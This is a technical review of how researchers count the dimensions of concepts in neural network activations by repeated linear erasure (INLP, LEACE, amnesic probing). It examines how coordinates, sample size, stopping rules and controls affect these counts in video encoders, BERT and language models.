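With no penalty and a = 1, the residual R² is about 0.13, compared with 0.64 before the removal. No other shear gives a higher value, and a and 1/a always give the same one. A loop that stops once R² falls below 0.1 would count two directions only for shears between about 0.57 and 1.74, and one for all others. With λ = 10, the residual R² at a = 1 is about 0.004, which few practical stopping rules would detect. The theorem shows that the count is not a property of the concept, but it doesn't show that every remixing changes a practical count.

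A second theorem covers probes with several outputs, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. S and N become lists of r numbers, the target is S itself, and each round removes every direction in the probe's weight matrix. The loop removes r dimensions in one round if there is no shear, but any shear makes it take two rounds and remove all 2r dimensions of the space. For an angle, r is two, so the removed rank is two without shear and four with it, while the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are both two.

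The gap can widen with more coordinates. In another test, Jin and colleagues hid a two-number target in eight coordinates and removed one direction per round. The loop stopped after two rounds when they only rotated the coordinates, but it took eight rounds in all 200 trials when they used mixings that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others. This fits the eigenvalue rule, since stretching gives the noise many different variances.

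### The same effect with finite data

In practice, these loops estimate probes from samples and stop at a threshold, so Jin and colleagues also ran a simulation using the settings published in the video study that prompted their critique. They drew random angles, set S to the sine and cosine of each angle, and added two noise coordinates of equal variance. The loop accepted a round if the new probe had an R² of at least 0.1 on held-out data and an average angular error of at most 80 degrees.

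For a target that equals S, the factor 2/π drops out of the formula, so without a penalty the expected residual R² is a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²). The runs with 4,000 examples came close to it:

| Shear a | Expected R² after one round | Average measured R² | Runs that accepted a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.002 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | – | 0 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.134 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.195 | 20 of 20 |
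| 2 | 0.14 | 0.132 | 20 of 20 |

The weak shear of 0.25 leaves a real signal, but one below the threshold, so the loop stops as if nothing were left.

With only 500 examples, the contrast disappeared. Nine of the 20 unsheared runs accepted a second round, compared with eight of 20 at a = 1. Short training may partly explain this. One hundred passes through 400 training examples in batches of 128 give about 400 updates, and Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per update. A weight that should be near one can therefore move only about 0.4, so the first round removes a direction the probe has not finished learning.

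### A stable count is not yet a meaningful one

The removal loop depends on the choice of coordinates because each step projects at right angles to the probe. Changing coordinates generally changes which directions are perpendicular, even though the probe can keep the same predictions by adjusting its weights. For example, if one axis switches from metres to centimetres, two slanted directions that were perpendicular no longer are, so the projection deletes something different.

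A metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. A matrix G represents the metric, and two weight vectors u and v are perpendicular when uᵀGv = 0. In ordinary Euclidean geometry, G is the identity matrix. Jin and colleagues proved that the loop does not depend on the coordinates if the researcher converts the metric along with the activations. When the activations X (one per row) become XA, G must become AᵀGA, and any penalty on the weights must change in the same way. Every round then removes the same information, so the scores, the removed rank and the count stay the same.

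The covariance matrix Σ of the activations converts in this way automatically. The covariance between the scores of two probes u and v is uᵀΣv, so when Σ defines "perpendicular", the word means "uncorrelated" in any coordinates. In the sheared example, the first probe's score is S, and a removal based on Σ subtracts the part of each activation that is linearly predictable from S. This leaves (aN, N), which doesn't contain S, so the count is one for every a. With a least-squares probe, this removal is the same edit as LEACE.

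The theorem doesn't favour covariance over any other metric, however. If a researcher takes the ordinary definition of right angles in the sheared coordinates at a = 1 and carries it over to the unsheared ones, the count is two in both, and just as stable as the count of one. The covariance matrix also depends on the dataset as well as the model, since a different selection of inputs has a different covariance.

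The count is uninformative for least-squares probes because one round of removal cancels all the covariance between the activations and the label. On the data used for fitting, the count is therefore one whether the label is gender, motion direction or the result of coin flips.

In practice, covariance estimates in high dimensions are noisy, so researchers often shrink them towards a simpler matrix or raise their smallest eigenvalues. Either adjustment generally breaks the exact independence from coordinates.

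### Remixing the features of a video encoder

Jin and colleagues tested whether coordinates matter in a trained network, using activations from layer 21 of V-JEPA2 for 1,600 photographs labeled by whether a hand was touching an object. In each test, they multiplied the activations by an invertible matrix that stretched some directions ten times as much as others. They then ran the removal loop in the new coordinates and converted the result back before training a fresh probe.

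The team divided the photographs into three parts, with no source video shared between them. They used one part to find the directions to remove, another to train the fresh probes, and the third to score those probes. Before any removal, the AUROC was 0.822 in both sets of coordinates. After ten removals, it averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the remixed ones. The remixed score was higher in all 25 comparisons, which covered five matrices and five ways of dividing the photographs, by 0.075 to 0.155. After one removal, the difference was already 0.033.

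Two checks in a related analysis support the geometric explanation. Under 20 random rotations, which preserve right angles, the scores matched the originals to within rounding error. Removing directions using the covariance metric gave an AUROC of 0.587 after one round and 0.518 after ten, however the coordinates were stretched.

These experiments are exploratory. The team had already used the validation data for several earlier choices, and five matrices are enough to show that the effect exists but not to estimate its usual size. In addition, the presence of a marked object almost determines whether a photograph in this dataset is labeled as contact. This doesn't affect the comparison between coordinates, because both sides use the same labels, but it makes the scores weak evidence about how the model represents touch.

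### Do a network's own coordinates matter?

A defender of the Euclidean count could reply that these remixings are artificial, because the later layers of a trained network take its particular coordinates as input, not a sheared version of them.

The reply fails in the simplest case, because we can change the network to match the new coordinates. If the activations h become Dh and the next layer's weights W become WD⁻¹, the output stays the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this change just before the last layer of a small image classifier. The classifier's prediction for each image stayed the same, but the image's ten nearest neighbours before the change overlapped with its ten nearest afterwards by only 0.72 on average. Overlap here is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so 0.72 corresponds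 to one or two of the ten neighbours changing.

Transformers are more restrictive because many of them pass the residual stream through RMSNorm, which divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, a multiple of its length. Rotations preserve length, so *SliceGPT* (2024) could rotate the internal space of such networks without affecting their output. *DOTResize* (2025) points out that applying an invertible matrix before RMSNorm does not, in general, give the same result as applying it after. LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate, which removes the activation's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can rewrite a LayerNorm network in RMSNorm form, after which they can again rotate its internal space without affecting its output.

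This partly supports the reply. In an RMSNorm transformer, rotating the residual stream does not change the Euclidean count. A shear does change it, and also changes the network's computation unless the normalisation is altered too. Jin and colleagues accept that researchers may study a model's Euclidean geometry, as long as they say so.

But normalisation depends only on the total length of an activation. The layers then read the result through weight matrices, which can weight one direction a hundred times as heavily as another. A layer can extract S with the weights (1, −a) as easily as with (1, 0). So perpendicular directions in the residual stream may not be separate components for the layers that read them, and testing whether they are requires intervening on the running model.

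The reply is even weaker for comparisons between layers or models. Each has its own coordinates, and usually no rotation turns one set of activations into the other, so their counts are not directly comparable. Many researchers also standardise activations before probing, by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This stretches the space, so the count applies to the rescaled coordinates rather than the network's own.

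### Errors in the estimated direction

Even the best removal method leaves some information about the label behind when it works from a sample. Jin and colleagues measured how much remains, using data with 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates and a label that depended only on the sign of the first. Removing that coordinate hides the label completely, so the guarding rank is one. They estimated the difference between the class means from n examples, projected it out, trained a fresh probe on 2,000 new examples and tested it on another 2,000.

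The problem is the number of irrelevant coordinates. The true mean difference has a length of about 1.6 and lies entirely along the first coordinate. In an estimate from n examples, half from each class, each of the other 1,023 coordinates contains random error with a variance of 4/n. When n is 100, these errors add up to a vector of length 6.4, four times as long as the true difference. The middle two columns below follow from this calculation, and the last contains the measured scores:

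| Examples used for the estimate | Angle between estimated and true direction | Share of the true difference left | AUROC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76° | 97% | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 52° | 79% | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 42° | 67% | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 32° | 54% | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 24° | 41% | 0.572 |

When the team removed the true direction instead, the fresh probe scored 0.499. Reducing the remaining share to a tenth would require about 160,000 examples.

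There is no second direction here, although a fresh probe's AUROC of 0.881 after one removal could easily look like evidence for one. The real features behaved similarly. On a larger set of contact photographs, a version of LEACE left an AUROC of 0.876 when fitted on 100 examples and 0.647 when fitted on 6,000. For video frames around the moment of touch, the score fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. Much of the remaining signal disappears with more data, though some of it may come from differences that LEACE is not designed to remove.

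A probe trained on the same sample as the removal has the opposite bias. The projection makes that sample's class averages exactly equal, so a logistic probe fitted to it learns nothing and its AUROC is 0.5 by construction, even if the removed direction was a bad estimate.

### Few examples and many dimensions

Small samples can raise or lower the count in a repeated-removal loop. Removing a poorly estimated direction leaves most of the signal in place, so the loop runs for more rounds. But later probes are poorly estimated too, and they may fail while plenty of information remains, which ends the loop early.

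The second possibility may explain the very low count in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026). Alam trained probes to separate physically possible clips from impossible ones, using 216 training videos and 768-dimensional activations from the video encoder VideoMAE. Accuracy started at 70.1% and fell close to chance within two or three rounds of removal, which Alam took as a sign that two or three directions dominate. Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 rounds for the same kind of judgment. The counts could differ because the models do, but a probe that starts at 70% also has much less room to fall than one that starts at 90%.

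When the dimensions outnumber the examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of its training set perfectly, even a random one, so training accuracy gives no information about the concept. After the first probe's direction is removed, chance differences in variance within the sample can let further probes succeed on the same data.

The new probe therefore has to be scored on examples that were not used to find the removed directions or to train it. Holding out random examples may not be enough, since near-duplicates can land on both sides of the split, so Jin and colleagues kept all images from one source video on the same side. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) studies how well word vectors and language models predict the locations of places. A random split tests only new places in familiar countries, so Barenholtz also held out whole continents.

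A probe's R² tends to rise with the number of features it receives, which complicates comparisons between models. In Barenholtz's study, the language models supplied 2,048 to 4,096 features per layer and the word vectors supplied 300, so Barenholtz included a comparison that reduced every representation to 300 principal components. Removal counts for models of different widths need a similar adjustment.

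### Shuffled labels and variance-matched removals

Held-out scores can still reflect something other than the concept. Wang and colleagues compared a probe with one trained on random labels. This comparison goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where every word type keeps the same random label wherever it appears. Barez and colleagues note that a small gap between the two scores leaves the result ambiguous, because the probe may have relied on spurious features.

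The best way to shuffle labels for a control depends on what else the probe could use to predict them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed states taken at different positions in a model's chain of reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels within each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual questions. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For gender in biographies, the equivalent would be to shuffle gender labels within each profession.

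Shuffled labels can serve as two different controls in a removal loop. Running the entire loop on them shows how many rounds luck and overfitting produce by themselves. Alternatively, a researcher can find directions with shuffled labels, remove them and then probe for the real label. This shows how much decodability is lost when the loop removes the same number of directions without choosing them for the concept. Jin and colleagues included this second control.

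They also removed random subspaces, some of which they matched to the probe directions by variance. This matching matters because variance in activations is often very uneven, so subspaces with the same number of dimensions can contain very different amounts of it. Suppose that 10 of 1,024 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of one. Ten random directions would contain about 1% of the total variance on average, while the ten strongest would contain half. If the probe's directions happen to be among the high-variance directions, removing them will do more damage than removing random ones, even if they have no special connection to the label.

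### Where the loop stops

Changing the threshold alone can double a count. Suppose R² starts at 0.97 and falls by 5% of its current value in each round. It drops below 0.3 after 23 rounds and below 0.1 after 45.

Joseph and colleagues give both of these thresholds for motion direction in different parts of their paper. The amount of data may also have affected the count. They report 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8 of one V-JEPA 2 model, which is 68 probes with two outputs each. In a separate steering experiment at the same layer, they trained the probes on 240 videos and found only 25 probes, or 50 dimensions.

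In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stopped removing directions when a probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They applied this rule to BERT with the word in question either visible or masked. For a yes-or-no label that marks the end of a phrase, they removed 22 directions with the word visible and 52 with it masked. For the start of a phrase, they removed 36 and 35. If these counts measured the size of a concept, masking the word would more than double the size of the phrase-ending concept and leave the phrase-beginning concept almost unchanged.

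Repeating the procedure can also change the result. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the experiment on visible words, INLP removed 765 directions for detailed part-of-speech tags, compared with 585 in the original study. They attribute the differences to random factors in the method. Mean projection and LEACE used 45 directions, one for each tag.

Some reported counts are too large to be numbers of dimensions. For the grammatical role of masked words, Elazar and colleagues list 820 directions, but the BERT model they used has only 768-dimensional activations. The figure is 20 rounds multiplied by 41 labels, so it is the number of rows of probe weights, some of which must have been redundant. The repeated removal had apparently deleted everything by the end, since BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 4.67%, exactly the same as after removing an equal number of random directions.

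The size of the test set matters as much as the threshold. On 72 balanced examples, a probe that guesses will score between about 38% and 62% in most trials. A rule that stops when a probe no longer beats chance significantly will therefore miss weak signals and stop too early. A rule that requires positive evidence of chance performance can stop too late. Jin and colleagues tried requiring the 95% interval for the AUROC to lie between 0.45 and 0.55 for three rounds in a row. With 200 test images, the interval is typically about 0.16 wide, so it cannot fit within that 0.10 range. Even a useless probe would need more than 500 images to pass. Jin and colleagues did not rely on the resulting counts.

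The treatment of scores below chance also affects the count. Alam reverses any probe whose validation accuracy is under 50% and reports the reversed score. On 72 videos, this rule would raise the average score of a probe that performs at chance to about 55%, the level at which Joseph and colleagues considered the possible-or-impossible distinction exhausted. Jin and colleagues instead chose each probe's sign on one half of the validation data and kept it for the other half. In one of their experiments, the median AUROC after ten removals was 0.447. Reversing the probe would have changed that to 0.553 and made an unstable result look like a remaining signal.

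### What to report with a count

Jin and colleagues conclude that a count is interpretable only with a full description of the procedure. They ask researchers to state the metric, the probe's loss and regularisation, any covariance estimate, the sample, the rule for the sign of a probe, the stopping rule, and how often the procedure used the test data. Researchers should report the number of rounds and the removed rank separately, and should not treat either as the sufficient dimension or the guarding rank. Because the scores fall so much with sample size and threshold, the whole curve is more useful than its endpoint, especially next to the curve for shuffled labels.

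The count of 22 dimensions for phrase endings in BERT depends on the procedure as well as the model. The loop used linear support vector machines trained on 100,000 words and orthogonal projection in BERT's own coordinates. After it had removed 22 directions, the classifiers came within one point of the majority rate. For the same label and activations, the guarding rank against linear predictors is one.

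## Copies, sub-concepts and circular variables

A signal can survive a removal because the network stores the same label several times, with any one copy enough to recover it, or because it divides the concept into parts, each with information that the others lack. Copies can leave something for a refitted probe to find, so a high erasure count alone doesn't show that a concept is divided into parts, though researchers often take it as evidence of this. Small models with known answers show how well the erasure count, the guarding rank and the sufficient dimension distinguish copies from parts.

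### Five small models

Suppose a label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two coordinates each equal y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so that h = (y + ε₁, y + ε₂). A probe on either coordinate alone is 84.1% accurate. The best probe adds the coordinates, which averages out some of the noise and raises accuracy to 92.1%. It points along (1, 1), which is also the direction of the difference between the class means. Removing this direction leaves only noise, so two equally good copies of the label give a count of one.

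If the noise in the second coordinate has a variance of 4, the probe gives that coordinate a quarter of the weight it gives the first. This probe scores 86.8%, and a probe refitted after removing its direction scores 64.5%, so the count is two. The network still stores one label in two places, and removing (1, 1) would still hide the label completely.

Suppose the concept "harmful" has two sub-concepts, weapons and fraud. Half of all prompts are safe, a quarter ask about weapons and a quarter ask about fraud. Their average activations are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with equal noise in both coordinates. The mean difference between harmful and safe prompts is (1, 1), and by symmetry a linear probe for harm points the same way. Removing this direction leaves weapons and fraud prompts on opposite sides of the safe prompts, where their averages cancel, so no linear probe for harm has a lower loss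 than a constant guess. But a probe trained only on weapons still works, as does a nonlinear probe that measures distance from the centre. Hiding harm from every probe requires removing both dimensions. If weapons prompts were three times as common as fraud prompts, the number of directions found by repeated removal would rise from one to two, even though the network was the same.

A circular variable, such as the direction of a moving ball, needs two coordinates because an angle of 359° is close to 0°. Suppose h = (cos θ, sin θ) plus equal noise, all angles are equally likely, and the probe predicts both coordinates. One round then removes two dimensions. The coordinates aren't copies of each other, since cos θ alone can't distinguish upward from downward motion. Jin and colleagues call the number of hidden variables behind a label its generating dimension. Here that number is one (the angle),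 although the sufficient dimension is two.

In the last model, x and y are independent, normally distributed coordinates centred on zero, and the label is x² + y². A large label is as likely to come with a negative x as with a positive one, so every linear probe fails before any removal, and the count is zero. A probe that can square one coordinate explains half of the label's variance using x. After x is removed, a new probe explains the other half using y, so the score stays the same even though the two coordinates hold different information.

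| Arrangement | Erasure count | Removed rank | Guarding rank, linear probes | Guarding rank, independence | Sufficient dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, equal noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies, noise variances 1 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equally common sub-concepts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Circular variable, sine and cosine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x² + y² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

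The table assumes unlimited data, least-squares probes, orthogonal projections and a loop that stops only when no linear probe has a lower loss than a constant guess. One of the simplest arrangements, a single label in two unequally noisy copies, has the highest count. Equal copies and sub-concepts have the same count and the same linear guarding rank. The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank for independence both distinguish copies from sub-concepts, but they are hard to estimate in thousands of coordinates.

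Some estimators of sufficient dimension miss the same kind of direction that linear probes miss. Sliced inverse regression groups the data by label value and compares the group averages. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) tested this method on a label equal to the square of a weighted sum of ten coordinates. The method failed to recover the direction because squaring makes the group averages equal. A related method that compares the variances within groups recovered it.

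The sufficient dimension also depends on how finely the researcher defines the label. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) notes that replacing a label with a function of that label can shrink the smallest sufficient subspace but never enlarge it. In the circular model without noise, for example, recovering the exact angle takes two dimensions, but telling whether the ball is moving right takes only one, cos θ.

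### An argument about redundancy

The x² + y² example comes from the comments on a 2023 forum post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. The post examined contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent answers to "yes" and "no" versions of a question. It ran CCS repeatedly, with each new probe perpendicular to the earlier ones, and found at least 20 probes with similar accuracy. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Removing the mean difference between true and false statements lowered accuracy to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes.

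The author concluded that the many good directions did not reflect "intrinsic redundancy" in the data. Alex Mennen, a commenter, disagreed. Suppose that every coordinate contains the same quantity X plus a tiny amount of independent noise. Removing the average of the coordinates hides X, but the data are redundant, because a probe could read X from any single coordinate.

In reply, the author distinguished two kinds of redundancy. Data have high correlation redundancy if many directions carry the same information, and high ablation redundancy if the information survives the removal of any one direction. The truth data had high correlation redundancy but not high ablation redundancy.

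Mennen answered that ablation redundancy is really a sign of nonlinearity. Suppose the label depends on the activations only through one score, v·h, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If we remove the direction Σv, every remaining direction w is perpendicular to it, so

Cov(w·h, v·h) = wᵀΣv = 0.

For Gaussian data, uncorrelated scores are independent, so removing Σv leaves no information about v·h or any label computed from it. If a signal survives the removal, either the data are not Gaussian or the label depends on more than one score. Mennen used the label x² + y², which depends on two scores, to show that a signal can survive a removal without being redundant with what was removed.

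Mennen's distinction is more useful here. For a yes-or-no label and linear probes, one removal is always enough. Ablation redundancy in Mennen's sense therefore cannot occur, and we learn nothing about the network from its absence for truth or gender.

There may have been 20 good probes because, as one CCS co-author suggested, two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space leave room for many separating planes. A Gaussian calculation supports this. If the noise is equal in all directions, we can choose 20 perpendicular directions that each capture 1/√20 of the length of the mean difference. When each class average lies ten noise standard deviations from the midpoint, a probe along any of these directions scores 98.7%, even though removing the single direction of the mean difference would hide the label. Untrained random probes averaged 75% on some of the post's easier datasets, but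 the scoring method could reverse their answers when accuracy was below 50%.

### Copies in trained networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found real copies in image classifiers. In the last hidden layer of sufficiently wide networks, neurons fell into groups that carried the same information plus independent noise. These groups appeared only when training used regularisation and reached zero training error.

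Their evidence came from tests described in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), not from a removal loop. Researchers picked random subsets of neurons, measured how well each subset classified images, and tried to reconstruct the full layer from it with a linear map. A good reconstruction with uncorrelated errors indicates that the subset contained everything in the layer except noise. This test can identify copies directly, including the equally noisy ones that a removal loop would count as a single direction.

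Copies can also lie outside the activations that a researcher edits. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove one dimension after an early block and so hide a measure of an object's spatial extent. The R² of a refitted probe fell from 0.903 to about zero, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels left it at 0.902. After the next attention step, the measure could be read almost as well as without the edit. Attention could have rebuilt it from other positions in the input or from nonlinear traces that LEACE does not remove. A guarding rank of one therefore applies only to the point in the network where it was measured.

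In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two methods for removing information about whether a model's answer to a question is correct. Before removal, probes for correctness had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94 across five language models. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered it to between 0.48 and 0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP lowered it only to between 0.58 and 0.75.

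They also ran a test relevant to sub-concepts. In Qwen2-7B, a classifier that compared each answer with the average correct answer and the average incorrect one had an AUROC of 0.913. Replacing each average with two or three cluster centres lowered this to 0.886 and 0.897, respectively. We would expect extra centres to help if correct answers fell into several distinct kinds. The result covers only TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe trained on the full activations from TruthfulQA scored only 0.47 to 0.50 on two other question sets and 0.69 on a third, so correctness may take different forms across datasets even if it is uniform within one.

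### Sub-concepts of harm, physics and truth

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harmful request, such as employment scams or racial hate. They stacked the probes' weight vectors and counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the total squared length. A single direction was enough in every layer except one. They concluded that the harmfulness subspace has very low rank.

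This number and the dozens of dimensions reported for motion direction come from different calculations, so they are not directly comparable. Shah and colleagues compared probes for 55 labels, whereas a removal loop repeatedly retrains a probe for one label. When they removed each probe's direction and retrained it, the new probes were also highly accurate, so a full removal loop would have given most of these sub-concepts a count above one.

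The low rank may also reflect the comparison group. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten safe prompts taken from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Anything that distinguished the harmful dataset from Alpaca, including style, could contribute the same component to all 55 weight vectors. Suppose this shared component is five times as long as the part specific to each kind of harm, and the specific parts are all perpendicular. One direction then accounts for 96% of the vectors' total squared length, although they span 55 dimensions. The study shows that a shared component dominates the probes, but it doesn't rule out many smaller distinctions among kinds of harm.

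The behavioural results don't settle the matter either. Removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 0.89 to 0.91, and removing only the dominant direction had the same effect. A change this small could mean that the extra directions are unimportant or that removal is a weak way to alter this behaviour.

Small samples can make concepts look more separate than they are. Alam trained separate probes for three physical principles in VideoMAE and found their directions 76° to 86° apart, which suggested that the model separates them. Each probe was trained on about 72 clips, whose representations were reduced to 64 components. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are typically about 84° apart, so much of the apparent separation could be estimation error.

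Transfer tests give better evidence for sub-concepts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied several domains of truth, including definitional, logical, fictional and ethical, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They first ran INLP on all domains together, then on smaller groups, and finally on each domain alone. For some domains, they removed 14 shared directions before looking for domain-specific ones. The domain-specific directions predicted truth accurately in their own domain but performed near chance in the others.

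Transfer was poor partly because the procedure had already removed what the domains shared. The high accuracy that remained within each domain is evidence of more than copies of a general truth signal, since copies would have worked in the other domains too. The first five directions did each work across all domains. They could be five successive remnants of one general difference between true and false, so finding five doesn't establish that general truth has five dimensions.

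Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes than the angle between their weights. They weighted the cosine by the covariance of the activations, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores. This measure predicted how well a probe would transfer between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. It can also help in a removal loop, because perpendicular probes with strongly correlated scores are detecting much of the same information.

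### Circular variables and motion in video

A circular variable is a single variable that needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation divides it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Its examples of features that can be divided are latitude and longitude, which might be independent, and dog breeds, which don't occur together. A circle can't be divided in either way, because knowing the cosine limits the sine to two possible values. Engels and colleagues found circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

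A model can usefully represent a single variable in more than the two dimensions of a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes embeddings of ordered concepts, such as months, as sums of waves with increasing frequency and decreasing size. Each added frequency can take up two more dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Haiku model, where the number of characters in the current line lies along a curve through several dimensions. An attention head twists this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger one, and this alignment indicates that the end of the line is near.

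Motion direction in the video encoders could be another such case, as Joseph and colleagues concluded in February 2026 after training 40 to 80 successive probes for it. However, the paper's stopping threshold differs between sections for both speed and direction. Its table of subspace sizes lists 15 dimensions for possible versus impossible physics at layer 8, while the main text gives about 20. The table also lists exactly 400 for direction in each of the last four layers, which looks more like the result of a 200-probe limit than a measurement.

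The scores for motion direction fell in a sawtooth pattern, repeatedly dropping and partly recovering. Joseph and colleagues took this as a sign of sine and cosine pairs, and did not see the pattern for speed. But their loop removed the sine and cosine directions in the same round, so a pair should disappear together. Removing directions also can't improve the best possible linear probe, so the recoveries must come at least partly from training or the limited sample.

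They also tried to steer the represented direction by editing the activations at layer 8. Using all the probe directions reduced the error to less than 0.5° from the target angle, compared with more than 80° for a single probe. They don't name the readout in the passage that reports these errors, but they refer there to an appendix where the readout was a linear probe trained on separate videos. With that readout, the error fell from 82.9° without steering to 11.9° with 20 steering probes. The 0.5° figure may come from the steering probes themselves, since the method chooses an edit that makes all of them predict the target.

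The appendix's separate probe is a fairer test, but it read the edited activations directly, so it doesn't show whether the edit affected later layers. It was also trained on only 103 videos with 1,024 coordinates each, and with so many more coordinates than videos, a linear probe can fit almost any labels.

More importantly, the need for many probe directions doesn't mean that steering needs many dimensions. Let y be the pair (sin θ, cos θ), and let

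B = Cov(h, y) Var(y)⁻¹,

which describes how the average activation changes with the sine and cosine. To steer towards a target y*, we can add B(y* − y) to the activation. This edit uses only the two dimensions spanned by the columns of B. A linear probe with weights W changes its prediction by WB(y* − y), and WB is close to the identity matrix whenever the probe's predictions are close to y. The edit therefore moves every accurate linear probe to roughly the right answer. Joseph and colleagues instead moved activations along probe weights, which can differ greatly from one accurate probe to another. Their result shows that a single probe's weights are a poor tool for steering, and a circle in just two dimensions could produce the same result.

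Other evidence in the study does support a distributed encoding, in the narrower sense that information about direction is spread across many neurons. Many individual neurons responded most strongly to a particular direction, and together these directions covered the full 360°. This is still compatible with a two-dimensional encoding. If neuron i has activation aᵢ cos θ + bᵢ sin θ, its response varies smoothly with θ and peaks at an angle determined by aᵢ and bᵢ. A thousand neurons with different values of aᵢ and bᵢ can have peaks all around the circle while their activations depend on the same two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ.

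The evidence for copies across the image is stronger. From about a third of the way through the network, probes could read direction from individual patches of the video, and probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other. But the main linear probes used activations averaged over all patches, which would mostly merge these copies, so the copies don't explain why dozens of those probes succeeded.

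A more direct test of dimension would be to average the activations for each of the eight directions in the synthetic videos, then count the independent dimensions along which these averages differ more than they do with shuffled labels. A plain circle would give two, and higher frequencies could raise the count to seven, the most that eight averages allow. A count above two would be evidence that the geometry of direction itself is richer than a plain circle, regardless of how many times a new probe succeeds.

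## Testing whether a model needs the removed directions

A count of the dimensions along which class averages differ describes only stored activations. To test whether a model needs those dimensions, researchers remove them while the model is running. They replace each activation h at a chosen layer with its projection Ph, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of the unedited model.

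### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues named this test amnesic probing. They reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when information about them is removed from its activations. They used INLP to remove six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer, just before the model converts its activations into words.

A drop in accuracy has two other possible causes, so the team added two controls. For the first, a matched random control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions to measure the harm from the size of the edit alone. For the second, they gave the missing property back to the model as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. If accuracy returns, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

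These are the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
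| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries accurately, but removing that information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a high probe score doesn't show that a model uses the property.

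The type of error shows more clearly than the size of the drop in accuracy whether a model needs the removed directions. When the team hid the target word and removed the directions for broad parts of speech, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, compared with 72.9% after removing random directions. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Across 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause this shift towards nouns and verbs.

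The lack of a drop for phrase boundaries is harder to interpret because it was measured only at the last layer. When the team hid the target word and removed the same properties from earlier layers, the middle layers mattered most (layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase, layer 6 for the end). Later layers can also rebuild what a removal deletes. After the team removed broad parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points.

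### One direction is not enough

Many studies shorten the test by removing only a single probe's direction. Jiang showed that the resulting change in performance doesn't establish whether the model needs the concept, though these studies take a large drop as evidence that it does and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

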